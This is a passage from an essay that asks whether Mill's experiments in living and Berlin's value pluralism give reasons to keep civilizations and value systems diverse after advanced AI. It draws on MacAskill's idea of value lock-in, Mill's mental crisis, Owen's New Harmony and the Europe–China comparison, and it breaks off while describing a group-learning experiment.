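# Mill's experiments in living and Berlin's value pluralism as reasons to keep civilizations diverse after advanced AI

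## The question, the two thinkers and four reasons for diversity

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field. If people build it, they may face a choice that no earlier generation had, between letting one value system spread everywhere and stay in place and letting many continue in different civilizations on Earth and perhaps beyond it. A value system is a connected set of ends and rankings by which a person, a society or an AI system lives or acts. If the single system were a decent one, would the world lose anything by settling on it?

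Philosophers argued over versions of this question long before computers existed. Two of the best-known defences of diversity come from John Stuart Mill, who held in 1859 that people should be free to try different ways of life, and Isaiah Berlin, who held a century later that ultimate human values are many and conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. Whether either argument gives a reason to keep many value systems going depends on what benefits diversity is supposed to bring, and on whether it would still have value once people had those benefits.

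### Value lock-in

For most of history, nobody could have made the choice permanent. Rulers and prophets tried to fix values for all time, but they died, their successors disagreed with them, and their institutions changed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that new technology could remove each of these limits.

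MacAskill's main example is a power strong enough to rule alone that wants to keep some constitution forever. It trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can) to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts that AI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and army robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all. From time to time it reloads the original copy to check that later versions have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Leaders might also preserve a regime by living indefinitely, or by designing their citizens to approve of it, which would leave little need for coercion.

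Value lock-in is a state in which one value system, or a fixed set of them, becomes practically impossible to change. It is only "practically" impossible because, as MacAskill points out, in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never will. He therefore prefers a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which makes lock-in a matter of degree: it happens when the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and his view that about a third of the variance in how well the future goes will disappear this century is a guess. But the philosophical question arises as long as there is a real chance that somebody could make a value system permanent.

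Lock-in and diversity can coexist. MacAskill notes that a single country could lock in its own values without conquering anyone. Countries could also bind one another with treaties that AI systems enforce. The result might be fifty civilizations with fifty value systems, none of which could ever change, whereas a single world civilization might remain able to change its values. Anyone who wants diversity after superintelligence has to say whether the number of value systems matters or their capacity to change, and the answer depends on why diversity is good.

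### Mill and Berlin

Mill (1806–73) was an English philosopher and a utilitarian. He took happiness to be the only ultimate end, and judged conduct and institutions by how far they promote it. In *On Liberty* (1859) he gave up any appeal to abstract rights that hold independently of utility, so he could not use such rights to defend diversity. He had to show that the freedom to live in odd ways promotes happiness in some way. The third chapter is titled "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", and individuality here means developing one's own character, desires and plan of life through one's own choices. Mill also asks there for "experiments of living", ways of life that people try out, short of harming others, so that they and everyone else can judge their worth from experience.

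According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, the chapter argues that freedom to develop a character is good both for the person who has it and for the society around that person. The meaning of the first claim depends on what Mill meant by happiness. He defined it as pleasure and the absence of pain, yet he also wrote that its ingredients are various and that each is "desirable in itself". Some scholars conclude that he had moved away from hedonism, the view that pleasurable experience is the only thing of ultimate value, towards seeing happiness as the flourishing of a certain kind of character. According to the encyclopedia, there is little reason to doubt that he remained a hedonist. On the hedonist reading, individuality matters because of how it feels to live that way, while on the other reading it matters because living that way is part of flourishing.

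Berlin (1909–97) was born in Riga, saw both Russian Revolutions of 1917 as a child in Petrograd, and came to Britain in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* recounts that he taught philosophy at Oxford, then turned to the history of ideas, and had a lasting hostility to Soviet communism. He gave his inaugural lecture as professor, "Two Concepts of Liberty", in 1958. He argued against monism, the view that all values reduce to one or fit together in a single correct ranking. He defended value pluralism, the view that there are many ultimate values, that they can conflict, and that some are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. He gave a lecture on Mill, *John Stuart Mill and the Ends of Life*, in 1959, a century after *On Liberty*.

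*Two Concepts of Liberty*, a guide from Wolfson College, Oxford, to the surviving drafts of Berlin's inaugural lecture, calls the lecture his most discussed and most contested text. It says he built his case by accumulation and repetition and seldom set it out step by step. Anyone who wants to argue from his pluralism to a conclusion about how many civilizations there should be will have to supply some of the steps.

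Neither man discussed AI. The closest Mill came was to imagine automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted men and women of his own day for them. He used the machines only as a contrast, to show the worth of human character. Later readers who apply either man's argument to a world with superintelligence are extending it, and have to defend that extension themselves.

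### Useful, constitutive and good for its own sake

Calling diversity good can mean any of three things, which a dinner among old friends can illustrate. The bus that takes one of them there is a useful good (philosophers also say "instrumental"). It has value only because it leads to something else that is good, so if the friend could walk just as easily, losing the bus wouldn't matter. The conversation at the table is a constitutive good, because it is part of what the good evening consists of rather than a means to it. Had everyone sat in silence, the evening would have been different and poorer, however well they ate. The evening as a whole is good for its own sake, or has "intrinsic value" as much of the literature puts it, because it would have been worth having even if it led to nothing further.

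One can tell a useful good from a constitutive one by asking whether the same result could have come about without it. Another means could replace a useful good without loss, but a result that lacked a constitutive good would not count as the same result.

The categories overlap. A part of a good thing may also be good for its own sake, as Mill said of the ingredients of happiness. The conversation that is part of a good evening may also help one of the guests find a job. So a proof that diversity is useful would not show that it is *only* useful, and the claims that it is part of a good thing or good for its own sake would still be open.

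### Four reasons

Mill's and Berlin's writings suggest at least four reasons for preserving many value systems, though it is debatable how many of the four either man would have accepted.

1. *Discovery*: variety helps people to find better ways to live.
2. *Individuality*: different persons need different lives.
3. *Coverage*: several societies can realise goods that no single society can.
4. *Variety itself*: a world with more kinds of life in it is better for that alone.

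In practice the four reasons usually support the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell which of them justifies it. They would support different conclusions if people, or the AI systems advising them, already knew everything worth knowing about value. Anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has more reason to consider that possibility than Mill's readers had in 1859.

Discovery fares worst of the four reasons, because it supports diversity only while there is something left to find. Mill rests it on fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs may be mistaken, including our beliefs about value. He writes that different experiments of living are useful "while mankind are imperfect", and that diversity is a good until people become much better at recognising all sides of the truth. MacAskill gives a modern version of this argument in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence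 society should we aim for?*, where he warns against aiming at any fixed ideal society, because people in every generation have felt sure of their utopias and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He also describes a world of free experiment in which the best societies would win out over time. That is what should happen if diversity is a means of search, since a successful search leaves less of it.

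Mill's argument from discovery leaves a small reason for diversity even after a society has found the best way to live. He thought original people also "keep the life" in existing practices, which otherwise turn mechanical, and he asked whether those who do the old things should forget the reasons and do them "like cattle". Such a society might therefore want a few dissenters to remind everyone else why its way of life was best. But this values dissenters for their usefulness, and a good school might do the same job. Discovery also depends on people being able to notice what their neighbours have learned and copy it. If fifty civilizations were locked in, an outside observer could compare them, but their inhabitants could not act on the comparison.

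The second reason does better, because people would still differ even if we had complete knowledge of value. Mill compares lives to coats and boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouseful to choose from. But this reason combines two thoughts, and superintelligence affects them differently. If fit is what matters, a wise enough adviser could measure each person and prescribe the right life, and the alternatives would no longer be needed. But no adviser can choose on a person's behalf if the choosing itself matters. Mill clearly held this second thought as well as the first. He wrote that a sensible person's way of laying out a life is best "because it is his own mode", and that the human faculties grow only by making choices. Individuality is then a constitutive good, a part of living well, and we would expect variety when people who differ from one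 another each choose for themselves.

That last sentence depends on people differing, and they might not. MacAskill expects that the vast majority of future beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody selects. If the designers made them all alike, one pattern of life would fit them all, and they might all freely choose it. Individuality would give no reason to want more variety in such a world. It is not obvious that it would give a reason against creating that world either. Many people will find the prospect dismal, but they need one of the other reasons to explain why.

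The coverage reason comes from Berlin, who thought that some goods are incompatible, meaning that they cannot all be fully realised in the same life or society. Wolfson College, Oxford's *Isaiah Berlin's Key Idea* gives the simplest examples: more justice means less mercy, and more equality means less liberty. Perfect knowledge would not remove these conflicts, because ignorance does not cause them. Berlin thought a perfect whole, in which every value has its full due, was incoherent as well as unattainable. If he was right, no single society could fully realise every good, and the world could realise more of what is good by having several different societies. Diversity would be constitutive here too, because having both a merciful society and a strictly just one would be part of what it is for the world to contain more kinds of good, rather than a cause of it.

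However, the coverage argument needs the premise that it is better for every genuine good to flourish somewhere than for a few to flourish everywhere, and this does not follow from Berlin's claims about conflict between values. The argument also gives no reason to want another society that realises no new good. And it is compatible with lock-in, if the locked-in set of societies covers enough goods.

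If variety is good in itself, that reason for diversity would still hold even if we had complete knowledge. It is also the hardest of the four reasons to assess, because isolating it requires imagining a strange case. We have to picture a civilization from which nobody learns anything, which suits its members no better than another would, and which realises no good that is missing elsewhere. If variety is good for its own sake, the world is still better for having that civilization in it. Some people will feel that it is, but it is hard to be sure that they have set the other three reasons aside. Near the end of his chapter, Mill says that differences are good "even though not for the better". This sounds like support, but whether it is depends on the surrounding passage.

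### Persons, values and civilizations

"Diversity" can also refer to variety at three levels. Diversity of persons exists within a society, as when some people like rowing and others chess or study, to use Mill's examples. Diversity of values can also exist within a society, whose members may care about both liberty and equality and settle the conflicts case by case. Diversity of civilizations exists among large, lasting societies that each have their own institutions and value system.

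Any of these can exist without the others. A single liberal world state might let its citizens live in many different ways without any diversity of civilizations. Ten civilizations might differ from one another while each holds all its members to the same customs. Villagers who all live in much the same way may still have plural values, because each feels the pull of both loyalty and candour.

So an argument that supports diversity at one level may not support it at another. Individuality is first a reason for diversity among persons. It supports diversity among civilizations only where a way of life needs a whole society around it. A hermit can live in a liberal state, but nobody can be a nomad alone among fenced farms. Discovery can be a reason for diversity at either level, and Mill used it for both, crediting Europe's progress to differences between its peoples as well as between individuals.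 Coverage is first a reason for diversity of values, and it supports diversity among civilizations through the claim that one society cannot hold all values.

Wolfson College, Oxford presents the plurality of cultures' value systems as one of the most important results of the plurality of values, and explains that nobody can rank the many moralities by their nearness to an ideal blueprint. If so, that is an excellent reason not to treat a foreign civilization as a failed copy of one's own, but not yet a reason to mind if there were one civilization fewer. If two value systems cannot be ranked, a world with only the first is neither better nor worse than a world with only the second, but this leaves open whether a world with both would be better than either.

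## Mill's upbringing and Owen's communities: what an experiment in living can show

The argument from discovery assumes that people can learn what is good by living in different ways. Someone who spends a year in a monastery will find out what monks do all day and whether it makes them happy, but the year may not settle whether happiness was the right thing to look for. If people must judge an experiment in living by a standard they already hold, they can only learn better means to their existing ends, and a society that felt sure of its ends would have little use for such experiments.

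Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, describe a small case in which the standard of judgment shifts. A friend asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You would normally lie, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes, exactly as you predicted. Yet you may come away believing that people should be honest in such cases, which you did not predict. You have learned no new fact about your friend, but you have a new sense of what mattered, which Popper and Hänni treat as fallible data about morality. They think real cases give better data than imagined ones, partly because anyone can stop thinking about an imaginary dilemma without consequences. They cite a small study in which people thought they were really choosing between a shock for one mouse and shocks for five. These people were more willing to shock the one mouse than people who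 only imagined the choice were.

Even so, Popper and Hänni think most experiments in living test something more ordinary, such as whether a person suits a profession. The best-known argument that a life can test a whole theory of the good is about Mill himself.

### A Benthamite education

Mill's father, James Mill, was an ally of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism. James believed that people come to love or hate things because education or experience leads them to associate those things with pleasant or painful ideas. He concluded that teachers should lead pupils to associate pleasure with whatever benefits mankind and pain with whatever harms it. He taught his son at home, starting him on Greek at three, and for years the plan appeared to work. According to Mill's *Autobiography*, published after his death in 1873, Mill spent his late teens campaigning for reform and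 identified his own happiness entirely with that aim.

In the autumn of 1826, when Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and found that he would not. He had expected to get all his happiness from pursuing this end, and once it lost its charm he no longer cared about the means. That winter he carried on working from habit, and gave speeches at his debating society that he could hardly remember afterwards. He told himself he could not bear to live like this for more than a year.

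His explanation drew on his father's theory. Praise, blame, reward and punishment had tied his pleasure to the good of mankind, but the tie was artificial. The same education had drilled him in analysis, the habit of taking ideas apart to see which belong together. Analysis strengthens our grasp of causes and effects, because those connections exist in nature, but it weakens any connection that rests on feeling alone. So Mill still knew how to reform the world but no longer wanted to, and he compared himself to a man stranded at the start of a voyage with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail".

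About six months later he was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, and reached the scene in which the author, still a boy, loses his father and resolves to take his place in the family. Mill wept, and felt relief that he still could. Ordinary pleasures slowly came back, though he had relapses. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a kind of joy that anyone could share and that did not depend on struggle or hardship. This answered a fear he had about everyone's future as well as his own. If the reformers succeeded, and every person was free and comfortable, life's pleasures might stop being pleasures once nobody had to struggle for them. (He also worried that composers would run out of tunes.)

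Mill came out of the crisis still believing that happiness is the goal of life. But he now thought that people find it only by aiming at something else, and that they need to cultivate their feelings as well as their reasoning.

### Anderson's reading

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats this episode as a test of Bentham's theory of the good. Bentham held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. His seven measures of pleasure include intensity and duration, but none of them makes poetry better than a children's game that gives as much pleasure. Combined with James Mill's view that education can attach pleasure to almost anything, this theory predicts that a child whose teachers attach pleasure firmly enough to the general good will grow up happy and stay devoted to it. Few upbringings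 can have tested this prediction as thoroughly as Mill's.

The crisis counted against the theory because the prediction failed by Bentham's own measure. Mill had the beliefs and habits his father had aimed at, but they gave him no pleasure. The theory also offered him no way out. He already accepted that caring about other people would make him happy, but knowing this, he wrote, "did not give me the feeling". Anderson calls such theories self-effacing. They describe the good without any notion of excellence, and a person who thinks about life only in those terms loses the motives needed to live well.

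Mill later ranked dignity, beauty and nobility above merely pleasant sensations. On Anderson's reading, a higher pleasure is the pleasure of recognising that something is excellent. This would explain both his breakdown and his recovery. Mill's education had neglected his capacity to respond to excellence, so he was held to his aims only by artificial ties, which analysis then dissolved. His pleasure in Wordsworth survived analysis because it came from seeing something that merited it. Mill made a similar point when he told a friend that someone who knows a cloud at sunset is water vapour can still find it beautiful.

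Anderson considers this a valid test because a person in a crisis needs two things from a conception of the good. It has to be "personally compelling", so that the person can live by it, and it has to explain the person's predicament and help to resolve it. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes this as Anderson's "crucial test" and remarks that it makes an experiment in living therapeutic as well as a source of knowledge. Anderson treats evaluative concepts like the theoretical terms of a science, which are justified by helping to make sense of experience, so nobody has to observe nobility directly.

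Anderson's test is better at rejecting theories than at choosing among those that remain. Mill likened his mood in 1826 to that of Methodist converts at their first "conviction of sin". A Methodist preacher could also have explained that mood, and offered a cure that many people found convincing and helpful. The test would apparently pass Methodism for the converts and Wordsworth for Mill. Bentham's followers could even dispute the rejection of his theory by blaming the way Mill was taught. Mill himself thought his teachers had paid too little attention to how lasting attachments form. His life counts most clearly against the narrower claim that thorough training by praise and blame is enough to make someone love the general good.

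### Was it only Mill?

Mill's recovery is a single case and may show nothing about human beings in general, an objection that Clark (2010) states well in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*. Perhaps Mill stopped getting pleasure from one set of desires and luckily found another, much as people lose a sweet tooth and acquire a taste for olives. On this view, love and poetry did him good, but stamp-collecting might have done him as much good.

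Clark replies that calling this a change of tastes leaves out what Mill experienced. Mill felt that he had escaped from an alien set of aims and discovered needs that his education had neglected. Clark also thinks that the lives of real people who examine themselves carry more weight than the invented characters of much moral philosophy. That seems right, but a feeling of discovery can mislead, and the evidence for this one is mostly Mill's word. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the *Autobiography* notoriously guarded and notes that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from the draft. Clark admits that he is unsure how an argument for the value of love and poetry would go.

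Mill's Autobiography contains a case that is awkward for his theory. His friend John Roebuck, another follower of Bentham, read Wordsworth at Mill's urging and decided it was the poetry of flowers and butterflies. Roebuck loved Byron, who had only made Mill feel worse. Roebuck already had strong feelings, was more open to painful ones than pleasant ones, and wanted to dull them. Mill could have replied that Roebuck's sensibility was undeveloped, and he said something similar elsewhere about people who know the higher pleasures and choose the lower. But if he explained away every unfavourable case like that, no life could count against his theory.

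The objection is partly right, because one life cannot establish what is good for everyone. But one life can count against a theory that is supposed to hold for everyone, as Bentham's was. It can also suggest a hypothesis for other people to check against their own lives, in this case that human beings have needs nobody taught them to have. If the cure suited only people like Mill, his case would give less support to the argument from discovery and more to the argument from individuality, because he and Roebuck would have needed different lives. Either way, his case supports variety among persons, but so far it has no bearing on whole societies.

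### New Lanark and New Harmony

Robert Owen (1771–1858) ran his experiments on communities. He grew rich from the textile mills at New Lanark in Scotland, where he housed and schooled his workers and raised the age at which children began work. Owen designed the experiment, the villagers lived it, and Owen reported the result. Schliesser contrasts this with Anderson's picture of Mill, in which the person who lives the experiment also judges it and is trying to understand himself. Owen thought he was testing principles rather than people, and declared the principles "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". The mills were very profitable, but Owen published no protocols or data, and he had the villagers taught his principles from an early age, so their agreement with him would have proved little.

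In 1825 Owen began a more ambitious project by buying a whole town in Indiana from the Harmonists, a religious community that had spent a productive decade there, according to the University of Southern Indiana's *History of New Harmony*. He renamed it New Harmony and invited scientists, educators, artists and reformers to a "Community of Equality". *New Harmony, Indiana's immigrant history* (Mullen, 2023) reports that it attracted around 800 reformers who favoured communal property and equality between the sexes.

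The town was soon short of skilled craftsmen. COVE's *New Harmony, Indiana*, a page on a teaching site for literature and history, describes the constitution that members wrote in 1826, based on equal rights and duties, to unite the society and improve its management. It did not work, and Owen's open distaste for organised religion split the community. In 1827 New Harmony broke up into smaller communities, the last of which dissolved in 1829.

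People still disagree about what this showed. The University of Southern Indiana's *About New Harmony* blames personal conflicts and weaknesses in labour and agriculture. The Heritage Foundation's *New Harmony* criticizes the town's presentation to visitors for attributing the failure to Owen's frequent absences and unclear directions. The foundation, a conservative think tank, instead blames Owen's ideas, particularly the lack of any incentive to work or amass property. Each explanation fits both the events and the politics of somebody who might offer it.

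*New Harmony Communities* (Lockwood, 1902) describes the Harmonists, who had prospered on the same land before Owen arrived, as German communists. So common property cannot be the whole explanation for the failure of Owen's community, although it may work only among people who share a strong faith. New Lanark is a less useful comparison, because Owen kept a social hierarchy there and abandoned that hierarchy, along with much else, in Indiana. To find out whether equality was the problem, he would have needed a second New Harmony that differed from the first in little besides equality.

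New Harmony is a reason to value diversity only for its usefulness. People had a reason to try Owen's scheme once, and perhaps again under better management, but no reason to keep a failed community going just so that the world would contain one. The argument from discovery favours a steady supply of new experiments, which is different from preserving existing ways of life. It can also count unplanned benefits, such as the preschools and free lending libraries that the Heritage Foundation credits New Harmony with helping to introduce to the United States.

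### Neighbours who disapprove

Outsiders may also think that an experiment in living has gone wrong. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, imagines a small town in which John openly takes up a practice that most of his neighbours think immoral. Some want to gather at his house, shouting slogans and banging pots and pans. Others propose to ostracise him until he stops. Milder neighbours plan to reason with him privately, or to avoid him and advise their friends to do the same.

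Mill would forbid the pots and pans and the organised ostracism, because their purpose is to punish John for something that harms nobody else. He would allow the private arguments and the avoidance, since the neighbours have a right to speak and to choose their company. Swan objects that the permitted responses can have the same effect as the forbidden ones. If enough people separately avoid John, they have ostracised him without meaning to, and if enough people argue with him, he may give in to get some peace. Swan concludes that Mill must have cared mainly about whether people respect individuality, and less about whether they happen to undermine it. On this reading, a neighbour who lies to John to make him stop has wronged him even if John sees through the lie.

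That may be the right verdict on the neighbours' conduct, but their conduct still spoils the experiment. If John gives up because he is lonely, the town has learned how much it dislikes the practice but very little about whether the practice is good. Societies could do the same to one another. If all of a small civilization's neighbours declined to trade with it, as each would have a right to do, its poverty would be weak evidence against its way of life.

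### Could a civilization be an experiment?

An experiment in living is most informative when its subjects are willing, there is something to compare it with, the subjects can stop, people can tell what the result was, and others can learn from it. Mill's upbringing and New Harmony each did not fully meet at least one of these conditions. A civilization would have trouble meeting any of them.

Mill's upbringing is informative, but it is hard to say how much he suffered from Bentham's theory and how much from having no choice about taking part. New Harmony had the opposite problem, because people who volunteer for a utopia may be unlike everyone else. A civilization could have both problems in turn, since its founders might all be enthusiasts but their grandchildren would be born into it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) suggests a partial remedy. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States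 all experimented with systems of free labour after slavery, and the freed people contested the terms. Anderson argues that this led to more freedom than the abstract moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have produced. People who did not choose their civilization could still make it a better experiment if they had a say in how to run it and what to count as success.

Civilizations would be hard to compare because there would be few of them and any two would differ in thousands of ways at once. The dispute over why New Harmony failed would recur on a larger scale. More civilizations would help only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Popper and Hänni point out that ten experiments that share a flaw should change our minds less than ten with unrelated errors. Fifty civilizations that took advice from copies of one AI system could easily share a flaw.

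When people are free to leave a way of life, as the residents of New Harmony were, their staying is some evidence that it suits them. In a locked-in civilization, where people could not leave, staying would be no evidence. It is also unclear when to judge a society that may last indefinitely. An observer might have called Mill's education a triumph in 1825 and a disaster in 1827, and by 1859 might have given it some of the credit for *On Liberty*. A civilization could flourish for three centuries before a crisis like Mill's in 1826. Popper and Hänni concede that moral experiments may be a poor guide to actions that affect the far future, since good data might not arrive until then.

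Telling what the result was may be the hardest condition to meet, because a civilization's values shape how its members judge it. A society that prizes obedience will count its own obedience as a success. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how anyone can call a change of norms progress without begging the question. She proposes examining how the change came about, and trusting it more if people reached it by reducing bias or through experiments in living. But Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, argues that norms and institutions shape the relationships in which people develop their emotional responses to one another's concerns. If so, members would judge their civilization with feelings it had helped to form.

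Some results can still be interpreted, because a system sometimes rests on a prediction that people can check whatever their values. Fuerstein takes an example from Anderson's work on Britain's abolition of slavery. Before emancipation, people assumed that slaves would work only enough to survive unless forced to do more. Emancipation proved this wrong, and people could see that whether or not they supported abolition.

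Upbringing also controls feeling only partly. Nothing in Mill's education prepared him to answer no in 1826, and if Clark is right, he did so because his teachers had ignored some of his needs. But designers who could select the preferences of a civilization's members, as MacAskill expects people to do with AI systems, could leave such needs out. The members would never have a crisis like Mill's, and their contentment would be weak evidence that they lived well.

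Finally, a clear result helps only people who hear of it and can act on it. Mill wrote his autobiography partly to leave a record of his unusual education, and Lockwood called New Harmony "a social experiment station" that the whole world watched. But a civilization might hide its failures from its rivals, or be too far away for anyone to study closely.

The argument from discovery therefore supports small experiments that people can join and leave, inside societies that remain open to change, more than it supports a set of permanent civilizations. Some ideas do need a whole society, rather than a commune, to try them. Fuerstein's examples include the desegregation of American schools, which the Supreme Court ordered in 1954 against massive opposition that faded only over many years, as people lived with the change. The United States tried this by changing its own law, without needing another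 civilization to try it first.

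## Europe and China: how differences between societies might produce improvement

Mill thought Europe had worked like an experiment, though nobody had designed it as one. The third chapter of *On Liberty* is mostly about individuals, but in its last pages he compares whole societies. He argues that Europe kept improving because its peoples differed from one another, while China stopped improving because its people had become alike.

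### Mill's warning example

Mill calls China "a warning example". He thought the Chinese had been lucky to receive an unusually good set of customs early in their history, partly from men who deserved to be called sages. They also had an excellent system for impressing this wisdom on everyone and giving the highest posts to those who had absorbed most of it, by which he presumably meant the imperial civil service examinations. Yet according to Mill, despite advantages that should have made it lead the world, China had stood still for thousands of years, and only foreigners could improve it further.

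China is the chapter's closest example of a world that has settled on one decent value system. Mill's objection here is that people who all live by the same maxims stop improving, not that their customs were bad or that sameness is bad in itself.

Mill thought Europe had escaped China's stagnation because its individuals, classes and nations were very unlike one another, not because its people were better. They had taken many paths, "each leading to something valuable". People on each path would gladly have forced everyone else onto it, but their attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time they all accepted some of the good that the others had to offer. Mill concluded that Europe was "wholly indebted to this plurality of paths" for its progress.

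Mill also thought Europe was losing this advantage. He took from the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that people become unlike one another only where they have both freedom and a "variety of situations", and he thought that variety was shrinking every day in England. People of different ranks and trades had once lived in almost different worlds, but now they "read the same things, listen to the same things". He attributed the change to several causes. Political reforms narrowed the gap between high and low ranks, and schools gave everyone the same stock of facts and sentiments. Better communications brought distant people into contact, and commerce spread the same comforts and ambitions through every class. Above all, public opinion now dominated the state, so nobody powerful had an interest in sheltering dissenters.

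Mill believed China had stood still, but he expected Europe to keep changing. He compared its future to fashion, which lets people change their clothes once or twice a year as long as they all change together. A society like that keeps changing but tries only one thing at a time. He thought people had to resist this conformity early, because people who go without diversity for a while soon can't imagine it.

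### How separate societies improve one another

In Mill's explanation of Europe's progress, several societies try different things because nobody governs them all. They quarrel, but none manages to suppress the rest. Each can see how the others' ways have turned out, and then copies what has worked or combines it with something of its own. Mill describes the same process between two people. Meeting someone unlike us draws our attention to our own faults and the other person's strengths, and to the chance of combining the strengths of both into "something better than either".

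Societies need some separation to try different things and survive their rivals, and they need contact to see and copy each other's results. Galileo's last book benefited from both. After his trial in 1633, the Roman Inquisition would not let anyone print his work, so he sent the book to Leiden, where a Dutch firm published it in 1638. The Inquisition had no power over Dutch printers, but Dutch books could reach Italian readers. If one Inquisition had controlled all of Europe, the book might never have appeared, and Italians could not have learned from it if nothing could cross the borders.

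However, whenever a society copies a neighbour's practice, the two become more alike, which leaves fewer differences from which new discoveries can come. The communications and commerce that Mill blames for making Europeans alike also spread good practices. For improvement to continue, new differences have to appear at least as fast as copying removes old ones.

Mill expected the new differences to come from individuals. He writes that liberty is the only permanent source of improvement because it allows as many possible "independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". If he is right, one free society of a hundred million people might produce more novelty than fifty conformist ones.

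### The arithmetic of fifty attempts

Having more societies raises the chance that at least one finds an improvement. Suppose there is a better way to bring up children, and each society has a 2% chance of finding it in a given century. If *n* societies search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Independent societies | Chance that at least one finds the improvement |
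|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 250 | 99% |

These figures hold only if the societies are independent. Fifty identical societies would all find the improvement or all miss it, so together they would have the same 2% chance as one. If the fifty belonged to ten blocs, and the members of each bloc did whatever their leader did, the chance would be 18%. The number of societies is therefore a poor measure of diversity, at least for this purpose.

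Each additional society also adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Going from one society to fifty adds 62 percentage points, while going from 200 to 250 adds about one. Keeping societies apart usually does some harm, through lost trade or wars, and at some point adding one more will do more harm than good. That point comes later if there are many improvements to find, since an additional society might find one that all the others have missed.

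The calculation doesn't require the societies to exist at the same time. A single society that made one independent attempt every century would also have a 64% chance of success after fifty centuries. Having many societies at once brings success sooner and guards against a lone society giving up the search. Speed might matter less to a civilization that expected to last for millions of years, as long as it kept trying new things.

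As with New Harmony, the calculation gives no reason to keep a way of life that has failed. The failed society has already had its 2% chance, and a new one could make the next attempt just as well.

All of this assumes that people will recognise an improvement when they see one. It is safer to assume this about ploughs than about ways of raising children, as the disputes over Mill's own upbringing suggest.

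### Was Mill right about the history?

Much of what Mill believed about China was false. The Chinese invented woodblock printing and gunpowder under the Tang dynasty (618–907), and their sailors steered by magnetic compass under the Song (960–1279), so they had not stood still for thousands of years. They also did not all think alike. When Mill's book came out in 1859, rebels whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus had held Nanjing for six years.

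Some of China's history supports Mill's theory better than his own account of China does. Confucius and most of the other classical philosophers lived when China was divided into rival states, and a thinker whom one ruler ignored could seek the support of another. But the Chinese invented printing and gunpowder under a largely united empire, so the evidence from China is mixed.

Modern historians have defended better-informed versions of Mill's argument. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's lasting division opened the way to modern growth. He emphasises that nobody after the Romans united most of Europe under one empire, whereas Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunited China. Joel Mokyr adds in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that contact also mattered. European scholars corresponded across borders in what they called the Republic of Letters, so a thinker could flee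 a hostile ruler without losing his readers. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, cite a similar argument from Jared Diamond, who thought Europe's natural barriers were strong enough to prevent political unification but too weak to stop technology and ideas from spreading.

Derex and colleagues point out that economists often attribute the benefit of division to competition between states, which innovate because they have rivals. This explanation differs from Mill's and gives much less support to a diversity of value systems, because fifty states with identical values could still compete for land and trade. If European rulers improved their guns and ships out of fear of one another, Europe's advantage was having many rulers, and differences in character and culture between their peoples may not have mattered. Derex and colleagues think that competition probably contributed,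 but that Europe's division may also have led people to pursue different lines of technology.

The best-known challenge to these explanations is *The Great Divergence* (2000), by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz. He argues that the richest part of China, around the lower Yangzi, was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. He attributes much of the later gap to Britain's conveniently located coal and to the land and raw materials that Europeans obtained from the Americas. If he is right, Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years without pulling far ahead, so division alone was not enough. A defender of Mill could answer that rivalry between European states sent them to the Americas. But India also had many states for much of its history and had no industrial revolution of its own.

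There is only one Europe and one China to compare, so nobody is likely to settle whether division helped Europe. It seems plausible that it did where ideas could cross borders, but the evidence falls far short of supporting Mill's claim that Europe owed its progress wholly to its plurality of paths. These historians are also mainly explaining wealth and technology, where people largely agree about what counts as better. Europeans' failure to suppress one another also meant centuries of war, and some of what they learned from their neighbours was how to conquer other people. The history is much weaker evidence that division leads to better values.

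### Partly connected groups

Researchers can vary the connections within small groups, though they can't rerun European history with fewer borders. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd 2016), 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six. Each student had 72 turns to mix a remedy for a virtual virus, using three ingredients at a time. A few mixtures gave the player a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible. The new ingredients lay along two paths, A and B. A player could reach the third new ingredient on either path without knowing anything about the other, but had to combine the third ingredients from both to go further.

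In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every turn. Derex and Boyd split each of the other twelve groups into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three turns before returning to their own.

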